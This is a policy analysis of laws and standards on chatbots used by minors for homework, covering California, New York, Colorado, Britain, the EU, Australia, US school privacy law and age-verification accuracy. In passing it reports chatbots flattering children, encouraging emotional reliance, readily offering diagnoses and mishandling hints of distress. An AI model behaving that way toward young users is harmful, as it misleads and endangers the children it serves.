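New York exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for research, technical assistance or efficiency improvements, but only if the chatbot is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A general assistant fails that condition by design. A tutor that answers only algebra questions might pass, but the exemption doesn't mention education, so its maker would have to argue that homework help counts as research or technical assistance. Read literally, the condition also discourages the maker from letting the tutor give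 a helpline number to a student who mentions suicide, because that would be a response on a topic outside algebra. A court would probably not punish a company for giving the number, but a cautious lawyer might still advise it to have the tutor say only that it can't discuss the subject.

Colorado's HB26-1263 covers AI systems that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*). Seyfarth, an American law firm, reads the act as aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots, though a company could claim that its assistant is primarily a tool for writing or coding. The act exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) has asked the state to clarify that phrase. A service limited to mathematics may qualify, but one limited to homework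 probably doesn't, because homework covers every subject a school teaches.

### Google and the carve-outs

The definitions are this broad partly because earlier attempts to narrow them drew criticism. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a news report from March 2026, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a new Oregon law, and all but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service. Critics said this could exempt some of Google's and Meta's most popular chatbots. A student using an assistant inside a search engine or messaging app might have had fewer protections than one using the same model in a standalone app.

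Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. It is less certain that Google wrote the exemption. Similar wording in five states suggests a common source, but neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about it. An official at the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

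The bills also limited when a company had to treat someone as a minor. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's extra rules covered only account holders, so they left out students who used a chatbot without signing in. Safety advocates called this a loophole, but the Chamber of Progress objected that the wording could push companies to check everyone's age and collect more data.

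Google's proposal for a national law, *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, calls for guidelines on how AI interacts with minors, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a protocol that pauses a conversation about self-harm and directs the user to help. California's law requires much more than Google's proposal does.

### California's age duty

Adam's Law defines a child as anyone under 18. It requires a company to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under many other state laws, a company's duties begin only when it knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, so it can benefit from not finding out.

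The statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) directs companies to start with the age signal that California will require phones and computers to provide. Under the separate law that created the signal, an app's developer must request it when a user downloads and launches the app. Eichen and Leong explain that the law then treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age band. If the signal puts a user in the 13-to-15 band, the company can't claim it didn't know her age band because she entered a 1999 birth date.

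A lot of homework happens in a web browser, where the age signal may not arrive. When it doesn't, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law and reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. The state attorney general proposed rules for doing this in May and planned to finish them by the end of 2026. The draft allows face scans, identity documents, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. It does not accept a typed birth date or a minimum age in the terms of service as enough, though the methods it allows can also make mistakes.

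A company that keeps minors out must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but most of the other rules don't apply to it. Anthropic takes this approach with Claude, though asking people to affirm that they are 18 would not be enough under the draft rules.

A company that doesn't check ages must give everyone the protections, and it can't relax the default settings for anyone unless it has actual knowledge that the person is an adult. An adult who refused to prove her age would be limited to two hours of ChatGPT a day. Few companies will accept that, so the law will push them towards checking ages.

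### What a minor's account must do by default

From 1 July 2027, companies that admit minors in California must start them on settings that only a parent can change:

- no persistent memory;
- no push notifications;
- no more than one hour in a single continuous session;
- no more than two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are, so a 17-year-old whose parents don't know about linked accounts is limited to two hours a day, even the night before an exam. Companies must also actively promote parental controls and let parents block the chatbot entirely for a child under 16.

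The memory rule has exceptions that affect homework. A chatbot may keep information it needs for the child's safety and store preferences, including educational settings. Students aged 16 and 17 may reopen a saved conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law gives younger teenagers no such exception, which implies that a 15-year-old might be unable to return to yesterday's conversation about her essay. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company can also leave full memory on by default if it has effective controls, such as preventing the chatbot from using memory to extend earlier conversations on risky topics.

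Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from behaving towards minors in 14 specified ways. Some are extreme, such as encouraging self-harm. Others are closer to how chatbots normally behave: praising a child out of proportion to the context, claiming to be capable of emotion, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, and suggesting that the child needs to come back often. The list also includes trying to diagnose or treat a health condition. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a failure in one conversation would not necessarily break it. But a company would find it hard to defend a chatbot that offered diagnoses as readily as those that Mock and colleagues tested.

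### Crisis duties

Adam's Law requires a company to have a documented crisis protocol that gives the child timely support within the chatbot and a clear referral to a crisis service. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that could put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent. If it notifies a parent, it must tell the child.

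A company can therefore comply without alerting a parent. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, a bill author, lists parental notice of an imminent threat among the bill's requirements but doesn't mention the alternative. An earlier draft required companies to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours whenever a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law requires a company to notify a parent only when it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself in connection with the conversations. The company must then tell a parent if it practicably can, whether or not the accounts are linked, and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

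Both of the stronger steps require a credible and imminent threat, so neither would apply to the 15-year-old who sees no point in going to school. The law does little about hints like hers, which chatbots in the SAFE-Teen tests often handled badly.

The session limit could also interrupt this kind of conversation. She started at 10 p.m. and wrote the remark at 10:40, so the one-hour default would end the session at 11. The law has no exception to the time limits for a child in distress. The duty to provide timely support presumably continues, and a sensible company would show a helpline when time ran out, or let her keep talking and defend that decision later.

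### Six months without the old rules

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for users a company knows to be minors. The deletion takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, but the replacement sections do not become operative until 1 July.

Until July, California's chatbot law will not require the three-hour break reminders, the automatic disclosure to minors that they are talking to AI, or the measures against sexually explicit content. The duty to determine users' ages begins in January, so for six months companies will have to identify minors but will have few duties to protect them. A company that instead chooses to protect all users will have almost no required protections to apply until July.

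The suicide and self-harm protocol still covers users of every age. Companies must still disclose that a chatbot isn't human if it would mislead a reasonable person, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. But although SB 243 let an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a family will not be able to sue under that provision over a missing break reminder in March 2027.

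The gap is probably a side effect of aligning the two laws. TechNet had complained that they would set different reminder rules for the same conversation, and the committee's staff suggested making them consistent. The harm may be small, since OpenAI and others already have teenage settings and are unlikely to remove them for half a year. The gap matters more for companies that did only what SB 243 required.

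### Audits and penalties

Before a company releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, California will also require it to assess the risks to children and document how it has reduced them. An independent auditor must report on whether the company follows the law, first by 1 January 2029 and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption helps start-ups, whose trade group had complained of the cost, but it may also cover small companion apps.

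The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general receives a fuller summary and can demand the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Parents comparing two chatbots will learn less from the public summaries than from published test results.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. Families can also sue over breaches of the crisis, default and behaviour rules, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The June draft also allowed punitive damages, but the final law leaves them out.

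### New York's twelve barred features

New York's law regulates how a chatbot behaves towards minors. It has no time limits and no audits. From 1 January 2027, a company may not provide any of twelve "unsafe" features unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user is an adult. In shortened form, these are:

1. suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions;
2. claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
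3. giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals;
4. flattery or sycophancy;
5. unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response;
6. using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before;
7. deceiving minors about its mechanical nature;
8. any other simulated companionship that the attorney general bars by regulation;
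9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help;
11. putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
12. sexually explicit content.

Several of these rules would change ordinary homework help. A guided mode that presents itself as the student's tutor may imply a professional relationship. "I think your second paragraph is stronger" looks like a personal opinion, and "Great question!" could count as flattery. It is unclear whether a student's repeated trouble with fractions is a matter "personal to the user", and so off limits the next day.

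Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council of New York State argued in May that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That seems overstated, because a company can comply by making its chatbot blander. But the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation could persuade some companies to exclude minors, since the law doesn't define whether each message counts as a violation. Common Sense Media, which backed the law, called it the strongest of its kind in the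 country.

The rules on emotions are more troubling than the rules on flattery. When a student writes that she sees no point in going to school, SAFE-Teen, which clinicians designed, would have the chatbot ask what she means and whether she is safe. Asking is better read as a direct response, since she raised the subject, but a company's lawyers might worry that it is an emotional question that goes beyond one. If she mentions self-harm on Monday and returns on Tuesday, the rule on earlier sessions appears to stop the chatbot from using what she said. California's memory rule has an exception for the child's safety, but New York's does not. The attorney general could address both problems through regulations, which would be better than leaving them to the first lawsuit.

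New York is as strict as California about typed birth dates. A company may accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer at least two ways to check age, at least one of which either doesn't require a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information immediately after the check. Only the attorney general can sue under the law.

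The new law doesn't require a helpline or an alert to a parent. New York's 2025 law on AI companions does require a suicide protocol, but it is less clear whether that law covers a general assistant, because its definition is narrower and refers to retaining a user's history and starting unprompted exchanges (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025).

### Colorado

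Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act on 29 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must use "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account. This excludes visitors who never sign in, whereas California's duty covers every user. Companies must repeatedly tell minors that they are interacting with AI. The act also covers suicide protocols and false representation and requires an annual report, according to a legislative summary by the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

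The state's attorney general filed draft regulations on 11 August, combined with rules on automated decisions in areas such as lending and insurance. The attorney general did not have to write rules for the chatbot act but chose to, partly to settle what the annual report should contain. Eichen and Leong conclude that largely the same age checks will satisfy Colorado and California. If that is still true under the final rules, a company could run one system for both states and would have little reason to run a weaker one elsewhere.

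### Britain, the European Union and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) is a broad law about harmful content, and its duties to protect children came into force in July 2025. Services it covers that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use highly effective age checks to keep it from children. The act covers search services and services where users encounter each other's content. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that search several websites or databases, and sites where people share chatbots they have made. A private conversation with a chatbot that doesn't search fell outside the act as Parliament passed it, so whether the act covered a homework app could depend on whether the app searched for its answer. In February 2026 the government announced that it would apply the duties on illegal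 content to all chatbot providers. Those duties are narrower than the act's protections for children, which also cover material that is legal for adults.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in ways that cause significant harm, and it requires companies to make clear that a user is dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy and safety. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines advise platforms not to turn on built-in chatbots automatically for minors, but a standalone assistant that shows its answers only to the person who asked does not usually count as a platform under the Digital Services Act. Neither law limits how long minors can use a chatbot or requires companies to alert parents. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed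 a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

Australia relies on industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registers and enforces. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require age checks for chatbots that can produce sexually explicit material or other content unsuitable for children, including content that encourages self-harm. A company can reduce its duties by preventing its chatbot from producing such content, which is easier for a general assistant than for a companion app that sells romance. Australia's minimum age of 16, in force since December 2025, applies to social media accounts.

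| Jurisdiction | Age assurance | Defaults for minors | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Determine every user's age, starting with the device's signal, or protect everyone | From July 2027: no persistent memory or push notifications; one hour a session, two a day | Crisis referral; for an imminent threat, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline |
| New York | Establish that a user is an adult before providing any barred feature | Twelve barred features, from January 2027 | None in the 2026 law |
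| Colorado | Estimate the age of account holders, from January 2027 | Repeated disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Suicide protocol |
| United Kingdom | Highly effective checks where a covered service allows the most harmful content | Keep that content from children | No duty to alert parents |
| European Union | No general duty for standalone assistants | No exploiting of age-related vulnerability; disclosure that it is AI | None specific to chatbots |
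| Australia | Checks where a chatbot can produce restricted material | Keep that material from children | No duty to alert parents |

Only California has detailed rules on all three protections (age checks, content defaults and escalation), and its rules on defaults are more exact than its rules on escalation. A regulator can measure one hour more easily than it can judge whether a company should have recognised a threat as credible.

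### Congress and the courts

Congress is considering several bills on minors and chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, from senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The GUARD Act would bar minors from some chatbots. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, so a federal law might replace state rules as well as add to them.

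The greatest legal risk to the state laws is probably a free speech challenge under the First Amendment, which many earlier state laws on children's online safety have faced. The California committee's staff argued that a chatbot's output may get less protection than human speech because no person decides what each reply will say. They relied partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that a technology may weaken the link between its output and a person's right to speak. A Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defence in the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, but the parties settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

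The staff also wrote that the California bill mostly targets content that would get a human adult taken to court for saying it to a child. That description fits encouraging suicide or sending sexual material, but not flattery or personal opinions, which adults often offer children. New York's longer list of ordinary conversational habits therefore looks easier to challenge than California's limits on memory, notifications and hours, which restrict how the product works rather than what it may express. Users could still object to the time limits, since minors also have a right to receive information. Both states included clauses that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

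## What does school technology regulation cover?

School technology rules mostly cover tools that a school chooses, where a company handles students' information on the school's behalf. Some of these rules are stricter than anything in the new chatbot laws, but few apply when a student at home uses an account she opened herself. The chatbot laws put duties on the company regardless of who opened the account.

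### When a school can consent for parents

COPPA, the US children's privacy law, covers school tools as well as consumer ones. It requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, and it lets parents see and delete that data and stop further collection. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the detailed requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, now count as personal information. Companies must also get a parent's consent before using a child's data for targeted advertising or passing it to third parties, according to K-12 Dive.

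Because teachers can't easily collect permission slips for every website, the FTC lets schools consent on parents' behalf. Its guidance, as quoted by Inside Privacy (2014), gave "homework help lines" as an example of a suitable service. The company may presume that the school has the parents' permission, so some parents may never hear about the tool. The school's consent covers only information that the company collects for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose.

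A general assistant may have difficulty meeting that condition. If a company uses 11-year-olds' chats to improve a product that it sells to everyone, a school probably can't consent to that use. Similarly, according to National Law Review, COPPA can still apply to apps that children use both in class and for entertainment outside it if the company collects data for commercial uses.

In 2024 the FTC proposed adding school consent to the COPPA Rule. The proposal would have barred education technology companies from using data collected in schools for commercial purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Kids’ Privacy Rule Update Leaves EdTech, Students in Limbo* (2025). It would also have required contracts that gave schools control over the data, according to IAPP's *Unpacking FTC's COPPA Rule update*. The FTC dropped these provisions because the Education Department planned to amend its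 own student privacy regulations, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted.

PIPC, in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, called that "a flimsy excuse" that left schools and parents uncertain. The Department of Education had confirmed its plan in autumn 2024, but by July 2026 it was still only scheduling a proposal for that September, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). This delay has strengthened the criticism. Meanwhile, the FTC enforces its older guidance.

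COPPA stops at 13, so it does nothing for the 15-year-old with the chemistry worksheet, at school or at home.

### FERPA and the student's record

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers students of every age. It binds schools that receive federal education money, not the companies they hire. Cole (2021), in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a report for Congress, explains its two main rules. Schools must let parents see their child's education records within 45 days of a request and get a parent's written consent before releasing them to anyone else. Both rights pass to the student at 18.

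Companies usually get access to student records through FERPA's exception for "school officials", which can include online services. The company must do work that the school would otherwise give its own staff, and the school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records. In testimony to a House committee, Venzke described the law's exceptions as narrow and said it does not allow blanket disclosures. Clarke (2026) is more concerned, noting that the regulations were last significantly changed in 2011 and contain no clear cybersecurity requirements, even though schools now use hundreds of digital tools.

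The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act protects education records, which are materials that directly relate to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A saved chat on a school-managed account seems to qualify. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that papers students grade for one another are not education records before the teacher collects the marks, because nobody is yet maintaining them. By the same reasoning, a chat that disappears when the student closes the window might not qualify either.

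If saved chats count as education records, parents can ask to read them. Parents can't read their child's chats through a linked ChatGPT account, so a student who wants to write about her family may have less privacy from them on the school's account than on her own.

### State laws and school editions

Many states have added laws that bind companies directly. One of the first was California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, from 2014. It bars companies that run services for schools from selling students' information, targeting advertising at them or building profiles of them for purposes unrelated to school. But it excludes general-audience services, even those students can sign in to with a school login. The act therefore covers a version of a chatbot designed and marketed for schools, but not the consumer version.

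New York requires schools to publish a parents' bill of rights on data privacy. IS 281, a New York City school, tells staff in a notice not to share students' identifiable information with vendors that the city hasn't approved. A teacher who pasted a named student's essay into an unapproved chatbot would break that policy, but the student wouldn't break it by pasting in the essay herself, because it restricts staff.

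Companies offer school editions of general assistants partly to fit these rules. When Google launched Gemini for Education in 2025, it promised not to train its models on students' chats. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers later that year for American school staff and designed it to support FERPA compliance. The models are much the same as in the consumer products, but the school has a contract, users' ages are known and an administrator can switch features off.

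American rules cover data far more thoroughly than chatbot conversations. Even the Education Department's August 2026 guidance on choosing classroom technology is about learning. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ng, 2026) lists the five questions the guidance suggests: what learning problem a tool solves, when to use it, who should use it, for how long, and what evidence shows that it works. None of them covers how the tool responds to a student in distress.

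### England's standards for AI in schools

England has gone much further on what a chatbot should do. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January 2026, sets out what the government expects of AI products for schools and colleges. In the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, Bridget Phillipson linked the new mental health standards to well-known cases that raised fears about chatbots and self-harm. She also said AI should "encourage, not spoon feed".

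A product's filters should block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and when students misspell words. They should also work on any device when a student signs in with a school account, including the student's own phone at home.

The product should log prompts and responses, and alert staff when a student tries to reach harmful material or writes something that suggests she is at risk. A school must supply contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, before it can activate the product. Teachers should also get reports on how long each student uses the product and how personal the exchanges are. These reports protect students' privacy better than transcripts because they don't show what the students wrote.

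To prevent emotional reliance, a product should not claim feelings or a personality. It should avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, and even phrases such as "I think", except in a bounded role-play such as language practice. It should not start or engage in conversations about personal matters. By default it should have time limits that students can't bypass, and a student who reaches a hard limit is locked out until a teacher or administrator resets it.

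The department also expects products to detect signs of distress. The signs it lists include mentions of suicide, references to conditions such as depression or psychosis, more use at night, and phrases such as "no one will help". The response can range from pointing the student to support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead. A student writing a psychology essay on schizophrenia late on a Sunday would show two of these signs, so a product that sent an alert for every sign would give staff more alerts than they could handle.

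The most detailed rules deal with products doing students' thinking for them. By default, products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should ask the student to try a first step, give hints, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report when students let the product do their thinking, for example by pasting in text or clicking a button to reveal the solution.

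The Turkish experiment gives some support for this, but in the trial by Cao and colleagues, immediate answers worked better than hints. The standards are therefore more definite than the evidence supports. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material.

These standards are guidance, and suppliers are responsible for making sure their products meet them. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the update, which reflected many points students had raised in a consultation, but suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet it. How the standards apply in practice is also still unsettled. The University of Oxford is developing a resource with the department to illustrate this, and its *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples.

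### The European Union: grading is high-risk, homework help is not

Apart from its outright bans, the EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, choose their level of education, and detect cheating during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that proposes grades towards a final result as high-risk. A tutoring system that gives hints and corrections is not high-risk unless teachers use its reports to decide grades. The guidelines also exclude tools that students choose for themselves, as long as these don't lead to a recognised qualification. A student's personal chatbot account, when used for homework, is therefore not high-risk,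 and neither is most tutoring on a school account.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for education until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which probably include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

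Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore does not cover the distress detection that England wants if the filter reads only typed messages.

### Do the rules work?

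Enforcement has been slow, and most of it has concerned data. In 2023 the FTC took action against Edmodo, an online classroom platform, alleging that it had collected data from children under 13 without valid consent and used it for advertising. Edmodo had relied on schools and teachers to get parents' permission without giving them the information they needed to do so. The company, which had already stopped operating in the United States, agreed to a $6 million penalty, but the FTC suspended it because Edmodo could not pay. The case shows a weakness in school consent, since a company can assume that the school has asked the parents while the school assumes that the company follows the rules, and neither may check.

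A more recent case concerned security at Illuminate Education, where a hacker used a former employee's login in December 2021 to reach the data of about 10 million students. California, Connecticut and New York, relying partly on state student-data laws, obtained a $5.1 million penalty in November 2025, nearly four years after the breach. A month later, the company agreed with the FTC to improve its security and delete data it didn't need.

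Families cannot sue under FERPA, and the federal penalty for violating it is the loss of a school's funding. In August 2026 the Education Department settled with Topeka Public Schools over policies that, it said, kept students' gender identity from their parents. The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026) reports that the district denied breaking the law and signed partly to protect its funding, so the threat is evidently strong enough to change what a school does. But the department used the threat to enforce parents' access to records, which does not help a student whose data a chatbot company has misused. In a letter to states that month, the department did remind schools that FERPA still protects information they give to outside services.

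Human Rights Watch found the same gap between rules and practice in 2022, when it examined more than 160 education products that governments in 49 countries had endorsed during the pandemic. It concluded that 89% handled data in ways that risked or infringed children's rights, so a government's or school's approval was weak evidence that a product was safe. The audit predates ChatGPT, and neither it nor the two company cases tested how a product answers a student in distress, so they provide little evidence of whether England's newer standards will work.

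### One worksheet, two accounts

Suppose the 15-year-old does two similar chemistry worksheets with a chatbot, both at home on her own phone. She uses her school-managed account on Tuesday and her personal account on Wednesday. No country has all the protections in the first column, so the table lists where each one applies.

| Protection | School-managed account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
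| Age | The school supplies it | She types it, or the company estimates it |
| Choice of tool | The school can vet it and refuse it | She chooses it herself |
| Use of her data | School purposes, under FERPA and state law (US) | The company's terms and general privacy law |
| Parents' access to chats | Probably a right, if the school keeps them (US) | Usually none |
| Hints before answers | Expected by default (England) | Depends on the company and her settings |
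| Time limits | A teacher or administrator resets them (England) | A parent may set them |
| Signs of distress | Alert to the safeguarding lead (England) | Helpline, and perhaps an alert to a linked parent |

She uses the same phone in the same place on both evenings, so every difference comes from the account. On a school laptop, the school's web filter or separate monitoring software might still detect something on the personal account, but the contract would not cover that account. If a school banned chatbots, the first column would no longer apply and the second would stay the same.

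Some law applies to evening use in both countries. In Britain, data protection law and the regulator's children's code cover consumer services that children are likely to use. In the United States, COPPA still covers an 11-year-old with a personal account, but her parents must decide whether to consent because a school can't do it for them. From January, California's and New York's chatbot laws will fill some of the gaps for teenagers.

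### Which school standards could apply at home?

Companies can follow rules about a chatbot's behaviour without a teacher's involvement. A company could keep its filters working through a long conversation, test new versions before release, publish its crisis protocol, and stop its chatbot from flattering students or encouraging secrecy. Several of these measures would do adults no harm, so the company could apply them to everyone without knowing anyone's age. But to make hints before answers the default, it would have to know or assume that the user is a student, because an adult checking a formula for work would rightly object.

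Even then, England's version would need to be less strict. A student can type "x = 1" to get past the request for an attempt. At school, a teacher can see from the reports that she does this every night, but at home nobody reads them. A strict lock could also send her to another chatbot.

The limits on data now depend on a contract, but legislators could forbid companies to sell minors' chats or use them for advertising, whatever the type of account, much as California's 2014 law already does for school services. The obstacle is that the California law excludes general-audience services, which made more sense when such services were unlikely to help students with homework.

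The rule against personal conversation should apply only to school chatbots. A school chatbot that declines to discuss a student's feelings can direct her to an adult who knows her, and can alert that adult. If a chatbot on her personal account declines late in the evening, she might have only a helpline number.

Alerts and hard time limits also need someone to respond to them. Parents are the obvious substitute for teachers, and California's law gives them that role, but they can fill it only if they have linked the accounts. A safeguarding lead can also help a student whose trouble is at home, when alerting her parents might make it worse.

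## How can a service tell who is under 18?

A school tells the chatbot company how old its students are, but for personal accounts the company has to determine a user's age itself. Every method it can use is least reliable for people close to 18. Some methods let through teenagers who lie, some delay adults who look young, and some shut out people who don't have the required document or phone, or a parent to vouch for them.

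### A typed birth date

The cheapest method is to ask users for their date of birth, but a student can get past the question by typing an earlier year. This method almost never blocks adults, so nearly all its errors are minors it fails to identify. Ofcom, the British regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had registered as 18 or over. If minors did the same on chatbots, a service with 100,000 of them would treat about 33,000 as adults.

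A child who lies about their age when signing up can also lose protections early. Someone who opens a ChatGPT account at 11 and claims to be 13 will be only 16 when the age on the account reaches 18 and the default teenage safeguards end. Stricter limits on teenage accounts give students more reason to enter a false birth year.

### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, partly to catch false birth dates. Its model uses the age the user gave, conversation topics, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used and patterns of use over time. An account first classified as an adult's can be reclassified as a teenager's months later. OpenAI says it applies the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age.

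An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can appeal to Persona, an outside age-checking company, with a selfie or a document, and in Italy may need both. If the user uploads a document, Persona checks the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. Once someone has verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. This spares adults from repeated mistakes, but if a 16-year-old passes the selfie check once, there is no second system to catch the error. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that a teenager whom the check confirms as an adult leaves the teenage version.

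The only public error rate is second-hand. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure came out because OpenAI planned to let adults generate erotic content, and staff worried that minors would get access. OpenAI's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan, and the company delayed it.

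Keegan's article does not explain how OpenAI knew the users' real ages, which matters because the stated age is one of the model's inputs. If OpenAI tested the model on teenagers who had given their true birth dates, the 12% miss rate would be too low for those who had lied, and they are the users it is most important to catch. The figure also doesn't show whether most of the missed minors were 17 or 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, or any rate for adults wrongly flagged as minors.

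OpenAI has promised to choose the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age. That is hard to reconcile with a Common Sense Media test in which accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version even though testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. But the test accounts had little history of real use, and the model might well have identified a 13-year-old who had used the same account for homework for months.

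Adults have complained about being treated as minors. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about the same topics as teenagers may get the teenage version, even if they have long paid for the most expensive plan. A mother checking her son's algebra at eleven at night fits that description, as does a 30-year-old retaking school exams. Conversely, a 16-year-old who mostly uses ChatGPT for programming could look like an adult. She could also use a parent's account, or start a new one that lacks the history the model relies on.

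### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software takes one photo of a person and returns an estimated age. Developers train it on photos of people whose ages they know. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't compare the photo with others to identify the person, so a company can delete the picture as soon as it has the estimate.

The best public measurements of age estimation from photos come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an ongoing test open to any developer. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The tests used about 11 million official photos, consisting of visa pictures, police mugshots, immigration office photos and webcam shots from border crossings.

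On the immigration office photos of people aged 18 to 24, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the least accurate by 5.9. A service that accepted everyone with an estimated age of 18 or more would let in many 17-year-olds, because an error of one year would be enough. Services therefore set a higher threshold, and NIST tests algorithms at several. Under a policy called Challenge-25, the service accepts anyone with an estimated age of 25 or more and asks everyone else for another proof of age. A 17-year-old gets through on the estimate alone only if it is at least eight years too high.

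The higher age threshold burdens young adults. The table shows how four of the algorithms performed on office photos with the threshold at 25 and at 28.

| Developer (latest algorithm) | 17-year-olds accepted, bar at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, bar at 28 | Adults held up, bar at 25 | Adults held up, bar at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
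| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

The last two columns weight every age from 18 to 71 equally, so they understate how strict the policy would be for a chatbot popular with students. With the threshold at 25, Idemia's algorithm accepted 3% of 18-year-olds, 6% of 19-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds. Nearly every first-year university student would have to prove their age another way.

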